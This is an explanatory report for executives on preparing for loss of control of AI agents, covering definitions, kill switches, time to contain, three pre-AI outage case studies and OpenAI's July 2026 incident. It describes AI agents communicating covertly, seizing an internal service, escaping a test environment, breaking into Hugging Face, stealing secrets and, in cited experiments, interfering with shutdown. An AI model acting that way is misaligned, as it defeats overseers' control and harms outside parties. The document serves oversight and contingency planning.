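# How company leaders can prepare for losing control of an AI system: board oversight, contingency plans and kill switches

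## What losing control of an AI system means for a company

A company loses control of an AI system when the system acts outside the authority the company gave it and the people responsible cannot promptly stop or correct it. Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as email, databases or payment software so that they can take a series of actions with little human direction. An agent with permission to draft refunds might start paying them out, or one meant for a test database might start changing the live one. If an employee notices within seconds and shuts the agent off, the disruption is brief. If nobody notices until the end of the week, or only a supplier can shut the agent off, the problem is much larger, and directors and executives will have to answer for it.

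A mistake by an AI agent can do more harm than the same mistake by a chatbot. If an agent invents a fact, it may delete the wrong file as well as misinform its user. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes this as AI risk moving from information to operations. Company leaders can prepare by setting up oversight, deciding in advance who stops a system and when, paying for a kill switch (any mechanism that halts an AI system or cuts off what it needs to act), and making sure that people can override the system and that the work can go on without it.

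### Grades of lost control

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "loss of control." For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, searched for one in the AI literature and then in aviation, defense, carmaking and the nuclear industry. They found no consensus, and often several meanings within a single industry.

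Definitions written with governments in mind tend to set a very high threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly requires "no clear path to regaining control", and covers both people who passively cede control and systems that actively undermine it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is less demanding and does not require the loss to be permanent. It refers, as Perez notes, to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

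A company needs a lower threshold for loss of control than the first two definitions set. A payments agent that runs unchecked over a weekend could ruin a business, yet it would fall outside both definitions because somebody could still switch it off on Monday. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control comes in degrees and depends on whose control one means and at what level. So a company's operations staff may have lost control of an agent while the model's supplier could still cut it off.

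For a company's purposes three grades are worth separating:

- Overreach: the agent exceeds its authority, and a person or an automatic control stops it at once. Strictly speaking this falls short of loss of control. It is also the cheapest warning a company will get that its permissions are too wide.
- Persistent loss: the agent carries on, either because nobody notices or because it resists correction.
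- Spreading loss: the effects reach other companies, as when agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Halting the agent does not undo what has already happened on somebody else's machines.

Nearly all of this would fall into the lowest category of the *Playbook*, in which Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict". "Deviation" covers everything below the economic threshold that U.S. agencies use for national-level events, so it could include a company's bankruptcy.

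Resistance to shutdown gets more attention than inattention, probably more than it deserves at an ordinary company. Perez reviews the experiments, including more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models in which Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. But researchers had staged those dilemmas, and the models date from 2025. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was roughly 16%, among the lowest for any misbehavior in the benchmark. The more common failure was drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it crosses a line. In one study, a simple monitor flagged most of these violations three or four steps ahead. No one knows how often either problem occurs in the real world.

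### The definition in the AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers are considering their own definition. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, and in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

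The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. Its four examples are acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context, changing operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

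The bill's definition depends on whether the system pursued the intended goal, but a company would do better to look at whether the system exceeded its authority. Suppose an executive tells an agent to cut cloud costs and it deletes backups that it had no permission to touch. Lawyers could argue about whether the bill applies, because the agent was pursuing the intended goal. The company could establish the breach of authority much more easily, by comparing what the agent did with what it had permission to do. Unlike a company's definition, the bill also doesn't require that anyone failed to stop the system, so an overreach that lasted two seconds could qualify.

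The exemption for testing matters more. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the OpenAI breach began during a test of an unreleased model. When an agent enters an outside company's systems, that company suffers the same harm whether or not the agent was being tested.

The bill also covers only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at U.S. cloud prices, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It doesn't cover a bank that runs an agent only for its own back office. Most companies will therefore have to write their own definition of losing control. Copying the bill's definition would leave out tests and make some clear breaches of authority hard to classify.

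### How an agent works, and where a stop can act

The model at the center of an agent produces only text. An ordinary computer program sends it the task and checks its reply for a request to use a tool. If there is one, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. To use most tools, the program needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a person or program use another system. The whole system runs on computing power that someone owns or rents.

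Perez concludes from this arrangement that conventional measures will stop the program that acts on a model's output, whatever the model produces: revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection. These measures work because the program is conventional software. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, and a program with access to the account must send the email. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise does nothing unless a program executes it.

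| Part | What a stop there does | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its weights | Ends every agent that runs on that copy | Whoever holds the copy, usually the developer |
| Program that runs the agent | Ends one session, or all sessions of that agent | The company using it, or the vendor of the agent product |
| Tools | Removes one kind of action and leaves the others | The company using it |
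| Credentials | Locks the agent out of the systems that accept them | The company using it, or the owner of those systems |
| Computing power | Halts everything on those machines, including unrelated work | The cloud provider or the owner of the machines |

None of these stops is complete, because an agent may have scheduled tasks or sent instructions that outlast it, or started other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a form of revocation in which cancelling one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This works only if the sub-agents' credentials derive from the cancelled one. If an engineer gave each sub-agent a separate key, someone has to find and cancel those keys too.

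### What a developer can switch off, and what a deployer can

A developer is a company that trains an AI model and holds its weights. A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own work, usually one built on a model that a developer supplies. Some companies are both.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four controls available to a developer that runs its model as an online service: slowing a customer's access, suspending a customer, retiring a version of the model, and shutting down the platform. A company that deploys the model has narrower controls. It can end a session, disconnect the payment system or cancel the agent's login, but it cannot alter the supplier's model or stop it for anyone else. Cloud providers have other controls. In Perez's analysis, each of these parties can stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it.

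The developer and the deployer also know different things. The deployer knows that its agent should not have approved a particular invoice, but the approval may look like any other request to the developer. A deployer that relies on the developer to notice trouble may therefore miss such errors, because the developer does not know what the agent was supposed to do. The developer, however, may see a pattern across hundreds of customers that no single customer could detect.

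The broad switches can also cut off users they were not meant to affect. Perez describes a case in which an export-control order from the U.S. Commerce Department on June 12, 2026 required Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of two leading models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. It restored access in stages that ended on July 1.

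When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model, and the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. A deployer that runs a copy on its own hardware controls the off switch, but no supplier can shut the model down if the deployer's own staff do not.

### Time to contain

The damage an agent does depends heavily on how long it runs. Time to contain is the time to detect the problem, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time for the stop to take effect. These match the sensing, decision-making and intervention parts of what Chin and colleagues call a control loop, and control fails if any part fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts verification between detection and response. In a company, that check usually falls within the time to decide.

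A faster kill switch can prevent less harm than faster detection or a faster decision to shut down, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent takes ten wrong actions a minute. Staff notice after three hours, spend 55 minutes finding someone senior enough to approve a shutdown, and need five more minutes to carry it out. Over those four hours, the agent takes 2,400 wrong actions. A kill switch that works in one minute would prevent 40 of them. Letting the engineer on duty stop the agent without approval, so that the decision takes five minutes, would prevent 500. Detecting the problem within ten minutes would prevent 1,700.

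A delay in deciding to stop a machine can be fatal, even when the machine is simple. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026 and had clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which would have stopped the escalator immediately. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was available both times, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

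### Why these are executive decisions

Engineers build the mechanism for shutting down an AI system, but they lack the authority to make several of the choices that determine whether it works. One is how much power to give an agent. Stix and colleagues recommend that organizations focus on the setting in which they use a system, the resources it can reach and its permissions, because they can adjust these today, while nobody yet understands well how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. All three are business choices. Wider permissions make an agent more useful but its errors more damaging, and someone has to decide how much potential damage to accept for the added usefulness.

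*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists the losses that AI developers and their executives would find unacceptable, including losses of revenue, shareholder value, reputation, legal standing and human control over the company's own infrastructure. Stopping a system may protect the last three but reduce revenue and shareholder value. Shutdown is costly when the company depends heavily on the agent, and the manager who profits from the agent's work has little reason to call for it. An engineer who halts a product that earns money needs to know beforehand that the company will support the decision, and only senior management can promise that.

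Some evidence suggests that missing authority causes failures. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases kept, nothing stopped the system. That share probably overstates the problem, since a database of harms will contain few systems that were halted in time. The breakdown by type of case is more informative. In cases such as fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scoring where a stop was possible but absent, someone usually had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use them. For agents and physical machines, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop them. Executives who deploy agents therefore have to pay for that ability as well as assign the authority to use it.

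### How ready companies are

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, governance and security, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed it could do so within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 12% said their organization had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 39% did not know whether such a process existed.

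Respondents disagreed about who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. Twenty-eight percent named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. Only 36% reported that humans approve most AI actions before they take effect.

These answers are beliefs, and respondents who believe they could halt a system within an hour may never have done it. "Do not know" is also ambiguous, because an auditor may be unaware of a procedure that the operations team practices every month. The respondents come from ISACA's own professional field and may not represent companies in general. ISACA also sells training and credentials in AI audit and security, so it has some interest in finding a gap. The European part of the poll, with 681 respondents, took place between February 6 and 22, before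 the summer's incidents, and companies may have improved since.

The situation is worse than the answers indicate, because the question concerned halting a system once an incident is known and left out the time needed to detect it. An organization that can stop an agent within an hour of discovering a problem may still let it run for days before anyone notices.

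## How companies have handled earlier technology failures

Companies lost control of automated systems long before they had AI agents, and a few of those failures are publicly documented in unusual detail. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, flooded the stock market with unwanted orders in August 2012. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed millions of its customers' computers with a faulty update in July 2024.

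All three companies noticed the problem quickly. The worst damage happened because nobody was ready to disconnect the system, or because disconnecting it did not undo most of the harm.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | TSB, 2018 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Staff saw the positions at the market's opening; warning emails had begun 89 minutes earlier | Almost none | Less than 78 minutes |
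| Time to decide and stop | About 45 minutes | Online banking off about an hour after launch | Withdrawn 78 minutes after release, detection included |
| What the stop did not undo | Billions of dollars in unwanted shares | No way back to the old platform | Crashed machines, many of which needed repair by hand |
| Loss | More than $460 million | £330 million before recoveries, plus fines | Fell largely on customers; no agreed total |
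| Who answered for it | The company ($12 million penalty) | The company and its chief information officer (fines); the chief executive left | The company, which published its own analysis |

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes connected to the market

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed U.S. shares. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new program for retail investors' orders. Knight had written code for the program to use in SMARS, the system that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to market. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened next. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

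The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but did not delete it. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had traded enough shares, and they did not test whether the function still worked. In late July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring such a check.

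When the new orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept trading long after it had bought or sold all the shares the customers wanted. From 212 customer orders it produced about 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

Knight could have caught the problem before trading began. At 8:01 that morning, an internal system started emailing a group of staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. No one used them to diagnose the problem afterward, either.

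When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits, so staff had to remember them, and at high volumes its figures were late and wrong. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the large ones had come from. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutoff, because one of its trading groups had strategies that stopped when losses passed a limit, but it had not built one for the system that sent its orders to market.

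The people in charge at Knight knew that something was wrong but not what, and they left SMARS connected while the technology team looked for the cause. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected the most recent change. That activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such a rule, an engineer could have disconnected SMARS without understanding Power Peg.

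Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. The actual rate varied because it depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares and on how much the failed repair sped up the losses. At the average rate, disconnecting the system after ten minutes would have saved roughly $350 million.

Disconnecting could not cancel the trades already made. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Other investors had traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

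Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to exchanges. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The rule requires an annual certification that the firm's controls comply. The certification that Knight's chief executive signed for 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. The SEC faulted the certification, but no individual paid a penalty under the order.

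The wording probably mattered less than the reviews behind it. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had an earlier error to learn from. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that one system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

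### TSB: a fast stop with nothing to fall back on

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and ran on computer systems rented from its former parent, Lloyds. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it onto a British version of Sabadell's own platform, which a Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. The move took place over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018.

The *Final Notice* (2022) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives the timeline. Internet banking was live by 6 p.m. on Sunday and the mobile app by 6:45. About 40 customers soon reported that they could see other people's finances, typically those of relatives. At 7 p.m. TSB took all digital banking offline. Judged only as a shutdown, this was a good response, because somebody with the power to act saw a serious fault and used that power.

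But the bank had nothing to put in its place. It restored service at 2 a.m., but on Monday only about 10% of internet banking login attempts succeeded. Customers telephoned instead. TSB had planned for up to 50% more calls than usual, but technical faults left it with about a quarter of its planned phone capacity. Those who got through to the phone system waited around 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Others went to branches, where the new software was also crashing. On Tuesday morning TSB took digital banking down again, expecting to reopen it in an hour, but the outage lasted 17 hours. The worst of the digital problems eased on Thursday, but TSB did not return to normal operation until December 10.

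Returning to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible. Once the data had moved, TSB had only a very short time before the old platform shut down, and it had already given up its contractual right to the main alternative, a copy of the Lloyds system run by another supplier. The board made this worse by committing to leave Lloyds before testing was complete. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, the board approved the exit notice to Lloyds on April 10, but testing of how the platform would perform at full volume didn't end until April 17. The board and its delegates gave four more approvals between April 18 and April 22, and could have delayed the move at any of these points. Directors had seen the danger as early as December 2015, when they recorded in the minutes that the bank must not end up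 without a working IT infrastructure.

TSB later commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May. According to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, the lawyers accepted that the board had asked a number of pertinent questions. But it did not ask why TSB expected to be ready only four months later than first planned when some parts of the work were as much as seven months behind. Comparing those dates required no technical knowledge. The review also found more than 2,000 testing defects at launch, while the board had heard about roughly 800 of them.

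Nobody told TSB's board about another gap, so it could not easily have asked about it. The new platform used two data centers that were supposed to share the load and cover for each other. In the weeks before launch, TSB's IT staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one of them. They considered this a purely technical matter and decided informally, without documenting or escalating the decision. The two centers turned out to be configured inconsistently, which caused much of the trouble with online banking. The FCA thinks the original test would probably have found the problem. The board's main briefing paper was 972 pages long and did not explicitly flag the change. Paul Pester, the chief executive, who left a few months after the incident, later said that the board would never have gone ahead had it known.

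TSB's directors disputed parts of the review. In a statement published with it, TSB (2019) pointed to nine successful rehearsals and early launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, outside advice, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. Given this evidence, it would be unfair to call the approval careless, but much of it came from the people responsible for delivering the migration. Some of the internal reviews were also limited in scope or already out of date, and nobody appears to have discussed this with the board in time.

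Like the board, TSB's contingency planners were optimistic. The bank's incident playbooks covered the first 48 hours, and its practice crises assumed that staff would fix everything within days. TSB told the FCA that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought an incident on this scale possible. I suspect this is common, because managers who believe a project could fail badly usually postpone it. When a project does go ahead, the people writing its contingency plans therefore usually expect any failure to be small.

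In its results for the year, TSB (2019) put the cost at £330.2 million. Compensating customers and putting things right for them accounted for £125.2 million, repairs and advice for £122.4 million, fraud and operational losses for £49.1 million, and lost income for the rest. TSB expected to recover £153 million from SABIS, but Sabadell owned both companies, so this would largely move the loss within the group. About 80,000 customers switched their accounts to other banks in 2018, up from 50,000 the year before. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £48.65 million.

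The PRA also fined one person, TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca (*Final Notice*, 2023). He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm before joining the bank, and at TSB he was responsible for overseeing SABIS. His fine was £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. SABIS had written to TSB that the platform was ready, citing confirmations from its own key suppliers, but some of these were statements of intention, with tests still to finish. Abarca told the board that TSB could rely on the letter, but he had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims, and the letter was not in the board's papers. He had, however, played a major part in postponing the migration the previous autumn. The PRA penalized him for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier, and an executive can fail that standard without having caused the technical fault.

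### CrowdStrike: the update that counted as configuration

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where it can monitor nearly everything a computer does and block an attack early. A fault there can also crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates Falcon with new versions of the software and with frequent small files of detection rules sent from the cloud.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule whose definition listed 21 pieces of information, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because the tests and the early rules accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so the software never tried to read it. On July 19 a new rule required a specific value in that position, so the software tried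 to read an item that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

An automated validator had checked the new rule and passed it, but its designers had also assumed 21 inputs. The software lacked a routine check that would have stopped it from reading past the end of the list. Several safeguards existed, but each either relied on the same mistaken assumption or did not test it.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), which is quick by most companies' standards. By then, more than 8 million Windows systems had started crashing and restarting in a loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million, or over 100,000 for every minute the file was available.

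Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. It helped the others much less, because a computer that crashes during startup may not stay on long enough to download a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person. About 99% of the Falcon installations on Windows were back online by July 29, ten days later. CrowdStrike's customers, including airlines and hospitals, bore much of the cost even though they had done nothing wrong.

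CrowdStrike tested new versions of its software at length, including through Microsoft's certification program, but it treated rule files as configuration data and sent them out without a staged release. After the outage, it began sending new rules to a small group of machines first and pausing to check for crashes before each wider release. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the files, and hired two outside firms to review the software. All six findings in its analysis concern engineering, and none addresses who approved sending a file that could crash millions of computers to all of them at once.

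### What staged release and rollback could have prevented

Companies usually limit failures like these through staged release, which gives a change to a few machines or customers before the rest, and rollback, which restores the previous version. The CrowdStrike outage shows why staging appeals to engineers. The fault appeared almost as soon as a machine received the file. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had still taken 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

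Knight, however, did stage its release, installing the new code on a few servers at a time from July 27. The orders that would trigger the fault did not arrive until the stock exchange's program began on August 1, so several days without trouble proved very little. CrowdStrike's earlier rules of the same type had also worked in the field, but none of them used the twenty-first item, so they had not tested the condition that caused the failure either.

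TSB fell somewhere in between. It moved some services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, but these were simpler than what followed and depended on fewer suppliers. The early moves also led to outages and slow recoveries, which management treated as normal early problems when they deserved more attention. TSB then moved nearly all its customers in one weekend. It did so because moving them in groups would have cost more, it believed Lloyds would resist, and moving one product at a time would have split customers' accounts between two systems. Slaughter and May, as quoted by Tech Monitor, nonetheless found that TSB "did not give sufficient consideration" to whether a largely single move was right.

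Rollback has a worse record across the three cases. Knight's rollback spread the fault to seven more servers because the older version of the system was the dangerous one. TSB had no practical way to roll back. CrowdStrike's rollback helped only the machines that hadn't crashed. Rolling back also requires some idea of what went wrong and confidence in the version being restored, and people often have neither in the first minutes of an incident. Disconnecting a system requires less knowledge. Knight could have cut SMARS off from the market without knowing which server was at fault, though it would have lost some business that morning.

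These three disasters cannot establish how often staged release works or how much harm it prevents, because a fault that engineers catch on the first fifty machines produces no regulator's order and no news story. The main argument for staged release is that a fault does less damage before someone reacts if fewer machines are exposed. This holds only when the fault appears during the trial.

### Missing, bypassed and incomplete procedures

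Knight's failure supports the case for more written procedures better than TSB's does. At Knight, a written rule requiring one technician to check another's work might have prevented the whole episode. TSB already had board committees, an executive design committee, a testing forum, a risk function and internal audit, all overseeing one migration. The decision to skip the second data center still bypassed the forum set up to make it, because the people involved did not think they were accepting a risk.

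CrowdStrike had thorough procedures for new software, but the strictest ones did not cover a category of change that could do equal damage. An executive at such a company who asked whether it had a release procedure would be told yes. It is more useful to ask which changes can reach every customer, or every machine, without going through that procedure.

The people who skipped a step usually thought it was unnecessary, did not apply, or was someone else's job. They were seldom defying a rule they knew was important. More documentation would do little to prevent this unless it also listed which decisions had to go to someone more senior, including those that look purely technical.

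### What carries over to AI agents

Changes to a company's AI agents resemble updates to CrowdStrike's rule files more than releases of new software. Someone edits the agent's instructions, connects another tool, widens a permission or switches to a newer version of the model. Any of these changes can alter what the agent does across the whole company within minutes, and a release process written for code may not cover them. A supplier may also change the model on its own schedule, leaving the company with roughly as little control over the timing as CrowdStrike's customers had over new rule files.

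An AI agent that a team stopped using last year closely resembles Power Peg, Knight's old code. The agent may still have a working login and a scheduled task. It is easy to leave in place, and nobody will have tested it against anything that has changed since.

Knight's $2 million limit did not block its trades, and a spending cap on an AI agent will fail in the same way if it only displays a warning. The payment system has to refuse the transaction. TSB could switch off its new platform within the hour, but the old system was gone, so doing so left customers with overloaded phone lines and branches whose software was crashing. A company that lets its claims handlers go after giving their work to an AI agent may have made a similarly irreversible change without a board vote.

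### Where AI agents differ

The software in these three cases was faulty, but it did not pursue goals or adapt to the people trying to stop it. Power Peg kept sending the same kind of order. Knight's engineers made things worse by mistake, not because the software was working around them. An AI agent whose action fails may try another way to finish the task, which is normally what makes it useful. Blocking a single tool would be enough to stop ordinary software, but an agent may switch to a different tool. In the early minutes of an incident, it is safer to cut off all the agent's credentials than to guess which one it needs.

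Failures by AI agents are also likely to be harder to detect. Crashed computers, failed logins and billions of dollars in unexpected shares are difficult to miss. An agent that approves the wrong invoices or oversteps its permissions produces records that look like ordinary work, and the company may not notice the problem until the end of the month. The detection times in these cases, none much over an hour, are therefore closer to a best case for agents than to a forecast.

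The analogy is still worth using, because agents that resist being stopped seem to be the rarer problem at ordinary companies. Few business agents today could do damage at $10 million a minute, so speed does not set them apart from earlier technology.

Executives may feel the difference between a software fault and an AI failure most when they decide whether to switch the system back on after an incident. CrowdStrike's engineers found the exact item the software had tried to read, corrected the count, added the missing check, and could tell customers that this particular failure would not recur. A company that deploys an AI agent can seldom do the same for the agent's decision, because there may be no line of code to correct. The company can narrow the agent's permissions and add a monitor, but it will be restarting the same model that made the decision.

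## How OpenAI responded when its agents broke out in July 2026

OpenAI made such a restart in July 2026, after AI agents it was evaluating had taken control of an internal service. Staff discovered the takeover on July 5, repaired the service, and resumed the evaluations with the same model on July 7. Agents then left their test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

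OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is the fullest public record of what staff decided and when, though it is the company's own account. The evaluation measured how well models could hack, so OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that normally restrain them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity. No customer depended on the evaluation, so OpenAI would have lost little more than some research time by stopping it early.

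| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no stop |
| June 27 | An alert led back to the evaluation and the agents' messages | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | An intruder had administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline; resumed evaluations on July 7 |
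| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked whether it affected OpenAI's own data |
| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Evidence tied OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation entirely |
| July 23 to 29 | Versions of the model were still in use | Shut them down in stages |

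### The chances to stop before the break-in

The messages the team saw in late May were important because OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. If the agents could share what they found, each one could build on the others' discoveries. The research model was still in training, and OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one of its training runs because the training had rewarded the behavior. A halt in May might have kept the model from learning the habit, but a later halt could not have.

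On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't say why, but signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a hacking test. The agents had gained administrator control of the service on the evening of June 26, and responders apparently didn't discover this until July 5.

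Stopping the run on June 27 would have ended the agents' control after a day, but they kept it until July 4, when their heavy use of the service took it offline. Whether a stop would also have protected Hugging Face depends on what OpenAI would have done next. If it had closed the gap it knew about and started again, the outcome could easily have been the same, as events in July showed.

Responders took the service offline on July 5, the day they found the takeover. They revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version of the service running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. But they repaired the service without changing the model or asking why its agents kept attacking the systems around them. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and by the afternoon of July 8 they had a new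 way to exchange messages.

Restarting the evaluations on July 7 was probably the most damaging decision of the episode. By then, various people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet, and take over a service. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations off until someone put those facts together, the agents in these runs could not have broken into Hugging Face.

### Detecting the break-in

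The evaluations ran for twelve more days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it without OpenAI's help, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate, but the alert came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

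Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 UTC on July 19. The time to contain was about eight and a half days. Detection took all but the last five and a half hours of that, so a faster kill switch would have made almost no difference to Hugging Face.

In those last hours, the agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including some for the security tool that had raised the alert. Over the next two hours, they took over more of the company's research infrastructure and created a new administrator account. Responders did not know at first that the alert came from the evaluation, so they spent some of the delay finding out what to stop. OpenAI now expects a pause within 30 minutes when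 staff cannot rule out a severe alert. A pause that soon would have come two hours before the agents read the secrets.

On July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the break-in. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21.

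### Shutting down every copy of the model

Responders took hours to stop the evaluation once they had decided to, and much longer to stop the model. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down and its weights locked away. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (the ordinary running of a model) connected with the research model and the models derived from it, which suggests the earlier shutdown was incomplete. On July 28, it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. A day later, it found one more version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

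OpenAI reports no harm from the versions that kept running after July 20, so a faster shutdown might not have prevented any. Still, the last known shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI held the weights, ran the machines, and had strong reason to hurry. A laboratory makes many intermediate versions of a model, and staff cannot stop one they have forgotten. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company.

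### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI's two publications of August 26 differ on how much its staff could have been expected to notice. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have" done so.

OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the communication mattered. Yet one team had seen the messages in May, and responders had traced them in June. That information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart. TSB's board similarly lacked information that others in the company had about the untested data center.

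OpenAI also promises to clarify "decision rights", including who may pause an activity, isolate a system, or approve a restart. This implies that they were unclear before, and the company's account of the summer supports this. On-call staff "advised" against a stop on June 27, but OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised or who could have overruled them. It also doesn't name the person or group that approved the restart on July 7.

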